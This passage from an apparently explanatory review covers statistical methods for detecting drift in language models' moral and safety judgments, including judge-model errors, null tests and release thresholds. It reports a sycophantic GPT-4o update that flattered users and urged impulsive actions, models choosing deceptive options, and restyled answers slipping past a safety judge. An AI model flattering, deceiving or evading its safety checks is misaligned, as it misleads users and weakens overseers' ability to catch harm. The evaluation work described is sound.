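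Claude Sonnet 5's apparent bias was about +0.1 in the two configurations Huang highlights, compared with −0.91 for Sonnet 4.5. If the two releases were compared on a single yes-or-no form, this difference alone could look like a large moral shift. Questions on which a model has a firm answer can also hide these pulls. Gemini 3 Flash seemed almost unbiased, but it was near indifference on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curves suggested two large pulls in opposite directions.

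Huang's most practical alternative is to let the model state its decision in its own words and have a second model record which course it chose. Judge models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and never recorded opposite decisions when both found a clear choice. The recorded decisions also tracked the stance from separate numerical ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87. The judges had an easy task because each dilemma had two clearly described options, and answers in most suites need more interpretation.

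### Whether the judge's errors cancel

Kaplan's main judge, Llama-3.3-70B, was fairly reliable. In a sample of 60 replies, it agreed with the reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position. An AI assistant labeled all 60 replies, but a human labeled only 20 of them. Kaplan describes the judge as being from a different family than the tested models, which is true of Qwen but not of Llama 3.1 8B. The decline in the Llama model also appeared with a second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so the shared family is unlikely to explain it.

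Kaplan argues that a comparison over time does not need a perfect judge. If the judge makes the same errors before and after a change, those errors cancel when the researcher subtracts one score from the other. The judge could even be less capable than the model it scores.

A formula from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, makes it possible to check this argument. Let θ be the true share of acceptable answers, q₁ the share of acceptable answers that the judge labels correctly, and q₀ the share of unacceptable answers that it labels correctly. The expected score is:

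(q₁ + q₀ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀)

If q₁ and q₀ are the same for both models, the second term cancels on subtraction, and the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. Constant errors therefore shrink a shift but preserve its direction. With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the multiplier is 0.6, so a true fall from 80% to 60% appears as a fall from 78% to 66%, or 12 points instead of 20.

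However, the judge's errors may not be constant, because the later model may write in a way that misleads the judge more or less than the earlier one did. Kaplan supports the assumption that they are constant by citing a test in which two samples from the same model showed no difference. Those samples have the same style and so lead the judge to make the same errors, which means the test cannot show whether the errors stay constant when the style changes.

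A change in style alone can make a model look safer. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers in other styles. Human labels stayed almost the same, but the share of harmful answers that one safety judge missed rose by 24 percentage points. If 20% of a model's answers are harmful, a rise of that size makes the model look almost 5 percentage points safer with no change in substance. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that bias related to answer length varies between model families.

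In a particularly bad case from Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, two judges marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was more accurate by 4.8 points, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting the scores with a single set of error rates for both models widened Qwen's apparent lead to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

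Two checkpoints of one model should usually differ less in style than Gemma and Qwen, which are unrelated models. Kaplan's matched copies learned from answers to the same questions, so constant errors are more plausible there than between two commercial releases. But releases can change style abruptly. Chen and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. The new version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks. With the extra text removed, the share rose from 52% to 70%, so the model had become better at writing code even though its score on the same test had fallen steeply.

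Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model. This requires people to label a sample of answers from both versions, ideally without knowing which version wrote them. Error rates from another set of questions are a poor substitute, since a judge's leniency can vary between benchmarks. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient judge on one benchmark and among the harshest on another.

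Errors also fail to cancel when the judge can't detect the kind of change that occurred, as Kaplan acknowledges. A judge that records only whether a model refused will miss that the refusals have become contemptuous. A second judge helps only if it misses different things. Kaplan's two judges did differ a little. The one that scored from 1 to 7 picked up a small shift in Llama that the other missed, but it missed a change in Qwen's answers to harmful requests.

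### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a blind spot of this kind when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI published two frank accounts of what went wrong, but neither includes test scores, so outsiders can't check how close the tests came to catching the problem.

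OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a model update goes through. Staff run the update on prepared questions about subjects such as math, coding and personality, and test its safety, mainly against malicious users. Experts also spend time talking with it. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and looking at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

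The new model generally did well on the prepared questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag. No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance. The company weighed the testers' unease against the positive signals from users, launched the update, and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

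The A/B test was the most direct comparison with the previous version, but it was badly suited to finding this problem. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test relied partly on the same kind of rating. If users tend to reward agreeable answers, that preference would have both helped cause the shift and made it look like an improvement in the test.

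The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. It promised changes to training, more testing by users before release and a wider range of evaluations. In its second account, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to the release process and would treat behavior problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also planned an optional early testing phase for users and said it would publish known limitations with each update.

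A regression suite might have caught part of the shift. One dimension of Kaplan's pilot tests whether a model keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back, and OpenAI could have asked both versions such questions. These would not have covered the anger or the impulsive actions. Testing for those requires questions in which a user arrives furious or describes a reckless plan, and the testers' unease was a good reason to write some before the launch.

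## Telling a real shift from noise

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Two checkpoints will therefore almost always get different scores, even if training hasn't changed their judgment. Before concluding that judgment has shifted, a researcher needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce.

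### Comparing a model with itself

A researcher can measure the noise directly with a null test, putting every question to the same model twice and comparing the two samples as if they came from different models. The true difference is zero, so any observed difference is noise.

Kaplan did this for 40 combinations of weights and settings. On the self-interest questions, the two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. Kaplan gave each difference a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value 95% of the time. If there is no real difference, about 2 of 40 such intervals should exclude zero, and exactly 2 did. For the questions on accepting oversight, 1 of 40 excluded zero, and for those on harmful requests, none did.

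A null test can also expose bugs. Kaplan developed the method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), a study of whether cheaper ways of running a model make its answers worse. One technique it tested provably leaves the distribution of answers unchanged, apart from rounding errors, so any measured drop in quality had to come from the experiment. The test revealed two bugs that would otherwise have looked like drops in quality.

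However, a broken test that always returns zero would pass every null test. The researcher should also run the test on a model known to have shifted, such as one fine-tuned on harmful advice, and confirm that the test detects the change.

Temperature controls how random a model's choices are. Setting it to zero reduces noise, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against this because it changes the behavior under study. A model that approves of an action 60% of the time would approve every time, so a mild leaning would look like a firm position. Some noise would also remain, because rounding errors can change an answer even at temperature zero. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, reran an unchanged Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions, and 1.3% of its scores flipped between right and wrong. With different hardware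 or software, up to 2.8% flipped.

### Pairing the answers

Some questions are harder than others for both models. Subtracting the two scores question by question removes this shared variation. Miller gives the formula for the standard error (SE), which is the typical size of the chance error in a result. If r is the correlation between the two models' scores across questions, then the SE of the difference is:

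SE² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B

Treating the two scores as independent means setting r to zero, which usually overstates the noise. In one of the tests by Kübler and colleagues, running part of Llama's calculations at lower precision reduced its accuracy by 0.79 points, more than four times the paired standard error of 0.19 points. Without pairing, the standard error would have been about 0.44 points, and the drop would not have been statistically significant in a conventional test.

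With yes-or-no scores, this test uses only the questions on which the models disagree. If the model's judgment hasn't shifted, an answer is as likely to flip from yes to no as from no to yes. Out of 40 flips, a split of 22 to 18 is unremarkable, but 30 to 10 would be very unlikely by chance.

Flips that cancel out don't change the average. Another low-precision version of Llama scored differently on 8.7% of the questions but was no less accurate overall. Kübler and colleagues count this version as undamaged, which is reasonable when only accuracy matters. A researcher studying moral judgments would also want to know about the flips that cancel out. In the null test, the unchanged model flipped on at most 2.8% of questions, so a rate of 8.7% suggests that the lower precision did change the model's answers.

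Pairing still leaves two kinds of noise, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise arises because a model can answer the same question differently each time, and averaging several answers to each question reduces it. Data noise comes from which questions the researcher happened to pick, and only adding more questions reduces it.

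Wang gives an example with HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems. If one model solves half of them, another model's score must differ by 11 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise in an unpaired comparison. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The gain can be even larger for closely related models. In a comparison of two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, prediction noise was about six times the data noise. With one answer per question, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, just short of the usual cutoff of 1.96. Averaging each question's scores over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. All of Wang's data come from questions with correct answers, so the balance between the two kinds of noise may differ for moral questions.

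### Resampling whole questions

To calculate an interval for the paired difference, Kaplan used the bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with a different set of questions. For a battery of 30 questions, it works as follows:

1. Draw 30 questions at random from the battery, returning each one before the next draw, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the difference between the two models on the drawn questions, keeping all the paraphrases and repeated answers of each question together.
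3. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

It is easy to treat six paraphrases of one question as six separate questions, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The standard correction multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between them. In Kaplan's data the design effect reached 3, so 360 pairs of answers carried only as much information as 120 independent pairs.

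*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) shows that a score can be much noisier when many of its problems come from the same template. A score based on 100 math problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. When the 100 problems were ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Intervals meant to contain the true score 95% of the time did so only 51% of the time when they ignored the templates.

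For the same reason, Huang calculated intervals by resampling the dilemmas, not the 1.35 million answers.

Resampling whole questions is unreliable when there are few of them. With only ten templates, Qiu found that intervals from resampling whole templates contained the true score 85% of the time. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that standard and bootstrap intervals are too narrow for small tests even when the questions are unrelated. If no answer changes on any of 30 questions, the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point at zero, which wrongly rules out any drift. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which in this case would allow for changed answers on up to about 11% of such questions.

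Kaplan's 30 questions are enough for the bootstrap to be usable, but the bootstrap's intervals may be slightly too narrow. The null test can't show whether they are, because it compares two samples of the same model, so the true difference is zero on every question. A real shift can be large on some questions and absent on others.

### The smallest drift a test can detect

A test should come with its minimum detectable drift, the smallest change it would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. A conventional test flags a difference larger than 1.96 standard errors, which gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the true drift were exactly 1.96 standard errors, noise would push the measured value below the cutoff half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the true drift has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

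minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

Kaplan's batteries of 30 to 35 questions gave these values, in percentage points, for representative comparisons:

| | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

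The harmful-request battery is the least precise because each question has only one wording. On self-interest, the differences between rows mostly reflect how consistent the models are. Qwen gave the aligned answer about 95% of the time with reasoning on, which leaves little room for variation, and about 85% of the time with reasoning off. Llama gave it about 63% of the time.

Despite this, Qwen with reasoning on is not necessarily the easiest model to test, because the same underlying change produces a smaller drop near the top of the scale. In the earlier logistic example, the drop was about 3 points near the top and 23 in the middle. The 23-point drop would be easy to detect even on Llama, while the 3-point drop is at the limit of what Kaplan could detect on Qwen.

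Halving the smallest detectable drift takes four times as many questions, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. On Llama, a researcher could detect a self-interest drift of 10.8 points with 30 questions. Detecting a drift of 5.4 points would take 120 questions, and 2.7 points would take 480. A drift of 5 points would take 30 × (10.8 ÷ 5)², or about 140. This works only if the added questions are new, not paraphrases of the old ones.

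**Telling 0.4% from 0.9%.** Suppose a study reports that a model's rate of misbehavior rose from 0.4% to 0.9%. Miller's sample-size formula gives the number of replies needed from each version. If the replies are independent, it reduces to:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, the bracketed term is 0.0129 and the squared difference is 0.000025, so n is 7.84 × 0.0129 ÷ 0.000025, or about 4,000 replies from each version. At that sample size, we would expect about 16 cases of misbehavior from the earlier version and 36 from the later one. With 1,000 replies from each, we would expect 4 and 9, and chance could easily produce a gap that small.

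If the replies include several answers to each question, the number of replies needed is multiplied by the design effect. Kaplan observed a design effect of 3, which would raise the number to about 12,000. Kaplan also points out that researchers who use the eight best-known questions on emergent misalignment are sampling only eight situations, however many replies they collect.

### Reporting "no change" as a bound

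When an interval includes zero, researchers often report that they found no significant change. This could mean that the model barely moved or that the test was too weak to notice. Kaplan therefore reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% confidence interval. (The interval is 90% because the method checks for a rise and a fall separately, each at the 5% level.)

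Two of Kaplan's null results show why this helps. One fine-tuned copy of Qwen scored 1.2 points below its matched copy on self-interest, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. Llama trained on correct medical advice scored 2.2 points below the unmodified model, with an interval from −8.6 to +4.2. Neither difference is significant, and the two estimates are only a point apart. But the Qwen result rules out a change of more than 2.9 points, while the Llama result leaves room for a fall of 8. (The Qwen bound does not cover differences between servers, which could add up to about 3 points.)

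Evaluators still have to decide how large a change they will ignore, and they should do so before seeing the results. Kaplan did this in the study of cheaper ways to run models, but not in the study of drift.

### More questions or a better judge

Kaplan had the judge model score the same 600 replies twice to find out how much of the noise came from the judge. It gave the same label 98.5% of the time. In six self-interest comparisons, the judge caused 2% to 16% of the variability, and the randomness of the tested models caused 73% to 96%.

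These figures suggest that a more consistent judge would help only a little. Even if the judge accounts for 16% of the variance, removing all of its noise would shrink the standard error by only about 8%, about as much as going from 30 questions to 36. In the study of cheaper ways to run models, Kaplan also found that the judge accounted for only 8% of the variance.

But scoring replies twice measures only the judge's inconsistency. It misses mistakes that the judge makes both times, and these can shrink the shift that the researcher is trying to detect. With the error-prone judge in the earlier example, a true fall of 20 points appeared as 12. Making up for that would take nearly three times as many questions, so replacing the judge would be well worthwhile. Kaplan's judge was much more accurate, so adding questions was the better choice in that study.

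Another option is to collect several answers to each question, which doesn't require writing new questions. In an example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable drift from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Even with unlimited answers it would be about 6.6, because repetition doesn't reduce data noise. It makes sense to repeat each question a few times, then put any remaining effort into writing new ones.

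### Differences between training runs

Fine-tuning also involves chance. A number called the random seed determines details such as the order of the training examples, so different seeds produce different models from the same data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each of two small models on each of two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. They measured how often the resulting models complied with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, the rate ranged from 73% to 82% depending on the seed. Some of that gap came from randomness in sampling the answers, because the models answered at a temperature of 0.7.

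Kaplan's repeat runs agreed more closely. Two copies of Qwen trained on harmful advice with different seeds showed self-interest drifts of −12.1 and −12.4 points, and two copies of Llama showed −30.6 and −25.3. Two runs per model give only a rough estimate of how much training runs vary.

Resampling questions does not capture this variation, because it always compares the same two sets of weights. One comparison is still enough to show that the model a company is about to release has drifted. But to show that a particular dataset caused the drift, the researcher should train several copies on the suspect data and several on the matched data, each with a different seed, and check that the gap between the two groups is larger than the gaps within them.

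### Testing many dimensions at once

The more times researchers run a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, the more likely they are to get at least one false alarm. If they test seven independent dimensions and nothing has changed, the chance is 1 − 0.95⁷, or 30%. With twenty dimensions, it is 64%, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) confirmed by simulation.

The number of tests also grows quickly when researchers compare every pair in a series of checkpoints. With 12 checkpoints, this takes 66 tests for each dimension, while comparing each later checkpoint with a single reference takes 11.

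The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With seven dimensions, this raises the cutoff from 1.96 to about 2.69 standard errors. The minimum detectable drift then grows by about a quarter, and bringing it back to its original size requires nearly 60% more questions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. The researcher ranks the tests from smallest to largest p-value (the probability of a result at least as extreme if nothing had changed). The researcher then finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most 5% × i ÷ m, where m is the number of tests, and flags every test from rank 1 through i. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends this procedure as the default when there are many tests.

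Even the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure misses real effects. In one case simulated in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, three of the 20 outcomes had real effects, and a single uncorrected test would detect each one 81% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg detected 1.5 of the three on average, compared with 2.4 for uncorrected tests.

Drift can be concentrated in a few dimensions, as it was in Kaplan's pilot. Kübler and colleagues offer a "max drop" test to detect a drop that pooling all the answers would dilute. It divides each dimension's drop by its standard error and takes the largest result. Then it simulates how large that result would be if no dimension had changed. In their simulations, this test worked best when only one task got worse, while pooling worked best when the damage was widespread.

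None of these corrections helps if researchers try many ways of scoring the answers but correct only for the ones they report. They can guard against this by choosing the dimensions, answer categories and cutoffs in advance and reporting every comparison. A surprising result outside the plan can still be useful, but it needs to be confirmed on new questions.

### Setting the alarm

The conventional settings allow a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a drift of the minimum detectable size. This is a strange choice for safety testing, because a false alarm may take a few days to investigate, while a missed drift may expose users to a harmful model.

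A researcher can miss fewer real shifts by asking more questions. If the number of questions stays the same, raising the chance of detection from 80% to 90% makes the smallest detectable drift 1.16 times as large, and raising it to 95% makes it 1.29 times as large. To keep the smallest detectable drift the same, the researcher needs about 34% more questions for a 90% chance of detection, or about 66% more for a 95% chance.

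Lowering the alarm threshold also reduces misses, and its only drawback is more false alarms. The table below assumes that when a release has drifted, the true drift is 2.8 standard errors. For illustration, it also assumes that one release in ten has drifted and that a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Alarm threshold | False alarms when nothing changed | Missed drifts | Average cost per release, in false alarms |
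|---|---|---|---|
| 1.96 SE | 5% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 1.64 SE | 10% | 12% | 0.34 |
| 1.28 SE | 20% | 6% | 0.31 |
| 1.00 SE | 32% | 4% | 0.36 |

Under these assumptions, the conventional threshold has the highest loss of the four. The threshold with the lowest loss raises a false alarm for one in five unchanged models.

A developer can reduce those false alarms by retesting every flagged model on an equal number of new questions and acting only if the drift reappears in the same direction. With a threshold of 1.28 in both tests, the false-alarm rate falls from 20% to 2%. Misses rise from 6% to about 12%, because a drifted model must now be flagged twice. Both rates are still lower than with a single test at 1.96, and most unchanged models don't need the second test.

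Changing the threshold cannot make up for having too few test cases. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) simulated an automatic release check with 20 to 200 test cases. A simple rule approved a new version if its pass rate was no more than 3 points below the old one's. It let through 29% to 42% of versions that had become worse. A statistical check let through 22% to 35%. A more lenient setting of the same check let through 30% to 44% and still flagged 17% to 39% of versions that had not changed. The statistical check also treated the two versions' results as independent, so it did not benefit from pairing them.

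With much more data, missed shifts and false alarms can both be rare. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) describes an audit that examines cases one at a time and can stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Within 5,000 cases, it caught 651 of 660 deliberately introduced drops of 2 points or more, and it raised no false alarms in 2,406 runs where the new model was no worse. Half of its alarms came within 964 cases. Stopping early requires a method designed for it, because repeatedly checking an ordinary test until it crosses the threshold raises the false-alarm rate.

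When missing a shift would have serious consequences, developers can instead require evidence that any shift is small. They choose the largest acceptable drift in advance and release the model only if the equivalence bound is within it. With a limit of 5 points, the Qwen copy with a bound of 2.9 would pass on self-interest. Llama would fail because its bound is 8.6, even though the test found no significant change. Its developers would have to test it on more questions before releasing it.

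## Measuring what reasoning does when the weights stay the same

Measuring the effect of reasoning alone requires only one checkpoint. The researcher asks it the same questions with reasoning off and then on, ideally at several reasoning budgets, and compares the answers question by question.

### Setting up the comparison

The researcher needs several answers to each question at each setting, so that a null test can show how many verdicts flip by chance. The researcher also has to record how many tokens the model used, because models often use very little of their budget, and a study that finds no effect of reasoning may have tested a model that hardly reasoned. Huang gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a budget of 8,000 tokens, and it used a median of seven. At the "low" effort setting, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote no reasoning on 99.1% of calls. In *ReasonLab* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions,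 models at the medium setting used an average of 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens per question, or 7% to 20% of what they were allowed.

Reasoning also puts more text between the question and the answer, which might change the answer regardless of what the text says. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson gave models up to 512 tokens before they acted in a scenario. In one condition they reasoned about what was at stake, and in the other they restated the situation without evaluating it. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3 had both tended to act against their own judgment. Reasoning about the stakes brought their actions closer to that judgment than restating the situation did, so the content mattered, at least in part. The Llama result is easier to interpret because Llama finished reasoning within the limit in 90% of runs. OLMo-3 finished in only 8%, so it mostly acted on unfinished reasoning.

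### Comparing two different models instead

Many studies instead compare a reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, which mixes the effect of reasoning with that of training.

A 2025 study by Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini with GPT-4o on two classic dilemmas. In the trolley problem, diverting a runaway trolley kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, saving the five requires pushing someone into the trolley's path. The reasoning model more often gave the utilitarian answer, accepting one death to save five, and the researchers asked whether better reasoning was causing a "utilitarian turn".

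*How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (Himmelreich, 2026) repeated the test with four models and more prompts. On the trolley problem, the apparent shift came from the prompt's wording. Asking "Should I...?" caused GPT-4o to refuse, which lowered its rate of utilitarian answers. When the prompt asked whether the action was morally permissible, all four models gave utilitarian answers. The footbridge result held up better. Reasoning models tended to be more utilitarian across wordings, though they often refused or gave the opposite answer. This difference could still come from their training.

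Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared six such pairs in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), using 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car can save only one of two groups. A judge model labeled the considerations in each answer as consequentialist (about outcomes, such as the number of lives saved) or deontological (about duties and principles, such as treating everyone equally). Subtracting the deontological share from the consequentialist share gives a score from −1 to +1. The reasoning model scored higher in five pairs, by 0.03 to 0.34, and slightly lower in the sixth. The overall difference was only just significant (p = 0.041).

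Only two of the pairs, both from the Qwen3 family, shared the same weights. Their scores rose by 0.17 and 0.22. But the researchers told the "non-reasoning" models to think step by step before deciding, so even these pairs compare one kind of reasoning with another and do not show what happens when reasoning is turned on.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers asked models either to decide and then explain, or to reason and then decide. With the weights unchanged, reasoning first shifted verdicts substantially, raising the average from 0.64 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 means always saving the larger group. Yet the considerations the models stated became less consequentialist, falling from 0.23 to 0.05. Explanations written after a decision may differ from reasoning written before it, but the result shows that a shift in a model's stated reasons does not reliably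 indicate how its verdicts have shifted.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested whether an emotional story would sway decisions that should follow fixed rules, such as rejecting a loan applicant whose credit score is 672 when the minimum is 680. Across eight models, the story changed approval rates by −0.1 percentage points (interval −1.7 to +1.4). For two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, the change was −1.4 points (interval −9.3 to +6.5). Chun and Elkins take this as evidence that the stability extends to reasoning models, but the second interval is wide enough to allow a large effect. They also did not test the same weights with reasoning off, which limits what we can learn about the effect of reasoning. The reasoning traces are more informative, because in every trace they examined, DeepSeek R1 mentioned the story and then dismissed it as irrelevant to the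 rules.

### Five models with reasoning off and on

Madur kept the weights fixed, changed only the reasoning setting, and wrote 100 scenarios for the comparison. Fifteen were trolley problems, 25 concerned moral themes such as loyalty and authority, and 10 concerned current issues such as gene editing and autonomous weapons. Another 20 formed ten pairs of paraphrases. The remaining 30 were ten cases in three versions each, which differed only in details such as a person's race or nationality. No independent panel checked the scenarios.

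For each scenario, the models gave a yes-or-no verdict and then named which of six listed ethical frameworks they were applying. Each model answered every scenario three times at each setting, and Madur compared the majority answers.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdicts that flipped | Frameworks that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
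| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The two models that reasoned the most also changed the most verdicts, but the amount of reasoning does not fully explain the pattern. Gemini used about six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but changed far fewer verdicts. With 100 scenarios, the individual rates are also imprecise, and the 95% interval for Qwen runs from 4% to 15%.

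Some of these changes are probably noise. Even when the setting stayed the same, a model's three verdicts disagreed on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and its three framework labels disagreed on 4 to 22, depending on the model and setting. Madur concludes that reasoning changes the rationale more often than the verdict. That may be true, but the framework label has more room to vary by chance because it has six options and the verdict has two. A null test at each setting would have helped to separate the effect of reasoning from chance.

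Madur also asked whether reasoning makes models agree more often. With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 scenarios and disagreed on 21, including versions of the footbridge dilemma and a case about torturing a suspect to find a bomb. On the 21 disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with reasoning off, and 6.7 with it on. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

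This is weak evidence that reasoning produces agreement. The p-value is 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0025. Madur also picked the 21 scenarios because the direct answers disagreed, and some of that disagreement was presumably chance, so agreement on them would tend to rise in any second round of answers, with or without reasoning. The direct answers to the other 79 were unanimous, so agreement on those could only fall, and on four of them one model departed from the consensus when reasoning was on. Across all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1 out of 10.

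The demographic cases gave a more consistent result, with no model getting worse. DeepSeek's inconsistency score, the share of cases in which its verdict differed between versions of the same case, fell from 0.30 to 0.10. GPT-5.5 and Qwen fell from 0.20 to 0.10, while Claude and Gemini stayed at 0.10. But there were only ten cases, so DeepSeek improved on two cases and GPT-5.5 and Qwen on one each. The score also doesn't show which group received the harsher verdict.

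### Stances, ratings and decisions

Madur used a single answer format for each question, so a flipped verdict may not always reflect a changed opinion. Huang measured a model's stance separately by having it rate both options in a dilemma on numerical scales. With maximum reasoning, Claude Opus 5's stance moved by only 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1.

Reasoning had a larger effect on the format biases described earlier, such as a tendency to favor the word "no" or the last option. In Opus 5, the apparent yes-or-no bias moved 0.28 closer to zero. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it started at −0.91 and moved 0.70 closer to zero.

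Reasoning does not reliably remove these biases. As reasoning effort increased, GPT-5.4-mini's apparent bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 and then fell to +0.11. GPT-5.6-Luna's apparent bias stayed near −0.08, while its hidden tendency to affirm whatever a question proposed fell from +0.42 to +0.22. Huang's stance measurements are therefore better evidence on whether reasoning changes moral positions, and they suggest that it changes Opus 5's positions very little.

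A model's rating can also shift without changing the decision that seems to follow from it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) tested seven models with reasoning off and on, using a case in which two patients need the same kidney and one has damaged their health by smoking, drinking heavily or using drugs. With reasoning on, the average rating of that patient's responsibility for the disease rose by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and the rating of their responsibility for being denied the kidney rose by 0.56. Across three questions, average ratings from Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose by more than 0.7 points, while those from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite barely changed or fell slightly.

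The share of answers that left the choice to chance rose from 81.5% to 88.0%, although acting on those ratings would have meant giving the kidney to the other patient more often. When models rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose at random, they usually acknowledged the responsibility in their reasoning and then set it aside as an unfair basis for the decision. The shift was clear in the responsibility ratings but small in the decisions, so the measured shift would depend on which of the two a suite covered.

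The same study shows how much comparing different models can exaggerate the effect of reasoning. Across all 19 configurations, those with reasoning gave the kidney to the patient with no harmful habits 9.4% of the time, compared with 24.7% for those without. But the group without reasoning included models that the researchers never tested with reasoning on. One of them, Llama 4 Scout, chose that patient almost every time. It was one of only 11 configurations in the group, so it contributed about 9 of the 24.7 percentage points.

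### Honesty, cooperation and harmful requests

Reasoning shifts recommendations about honesty in a more consistent direction. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models choices in which honesty meant giving something up, such as whether to correct a manager who has praised you for a colleague's work and lose a raise as a result. When the models answered directly, they favored the honest option about 80% of the time. When told to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences first, models from the Gemma, Qwen and Olmo families favored it more often, and longer deliberation generally increased the effect.

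This does not necessarily mean that the models found good arguments for honesty. Yuan and colleagues removed the final decision from reasoning written by Gemma 27B and asked another model to predict it. The predictions were about 97% accurate when the decision was honest, but only 53%, close to chance, when it was deceptive. Deceptive answers also often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or sampled another answer, while honest answers rarely changed. They suggest that deception is less stable than honesty and that almost any change can disrupt it.

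Some of the apparent effect of reasoning may come from generating more text of any kind, which is why a filler condition is useful. Selection may also contribute, because a model that is honest 80% of the time will tend to return to honesty when someone resamples its deceptive answers. The scenarios that changed also overlapped little between models. Of those that moved from deception to honesty in at least one of two models, an average of only 17% did so in both.

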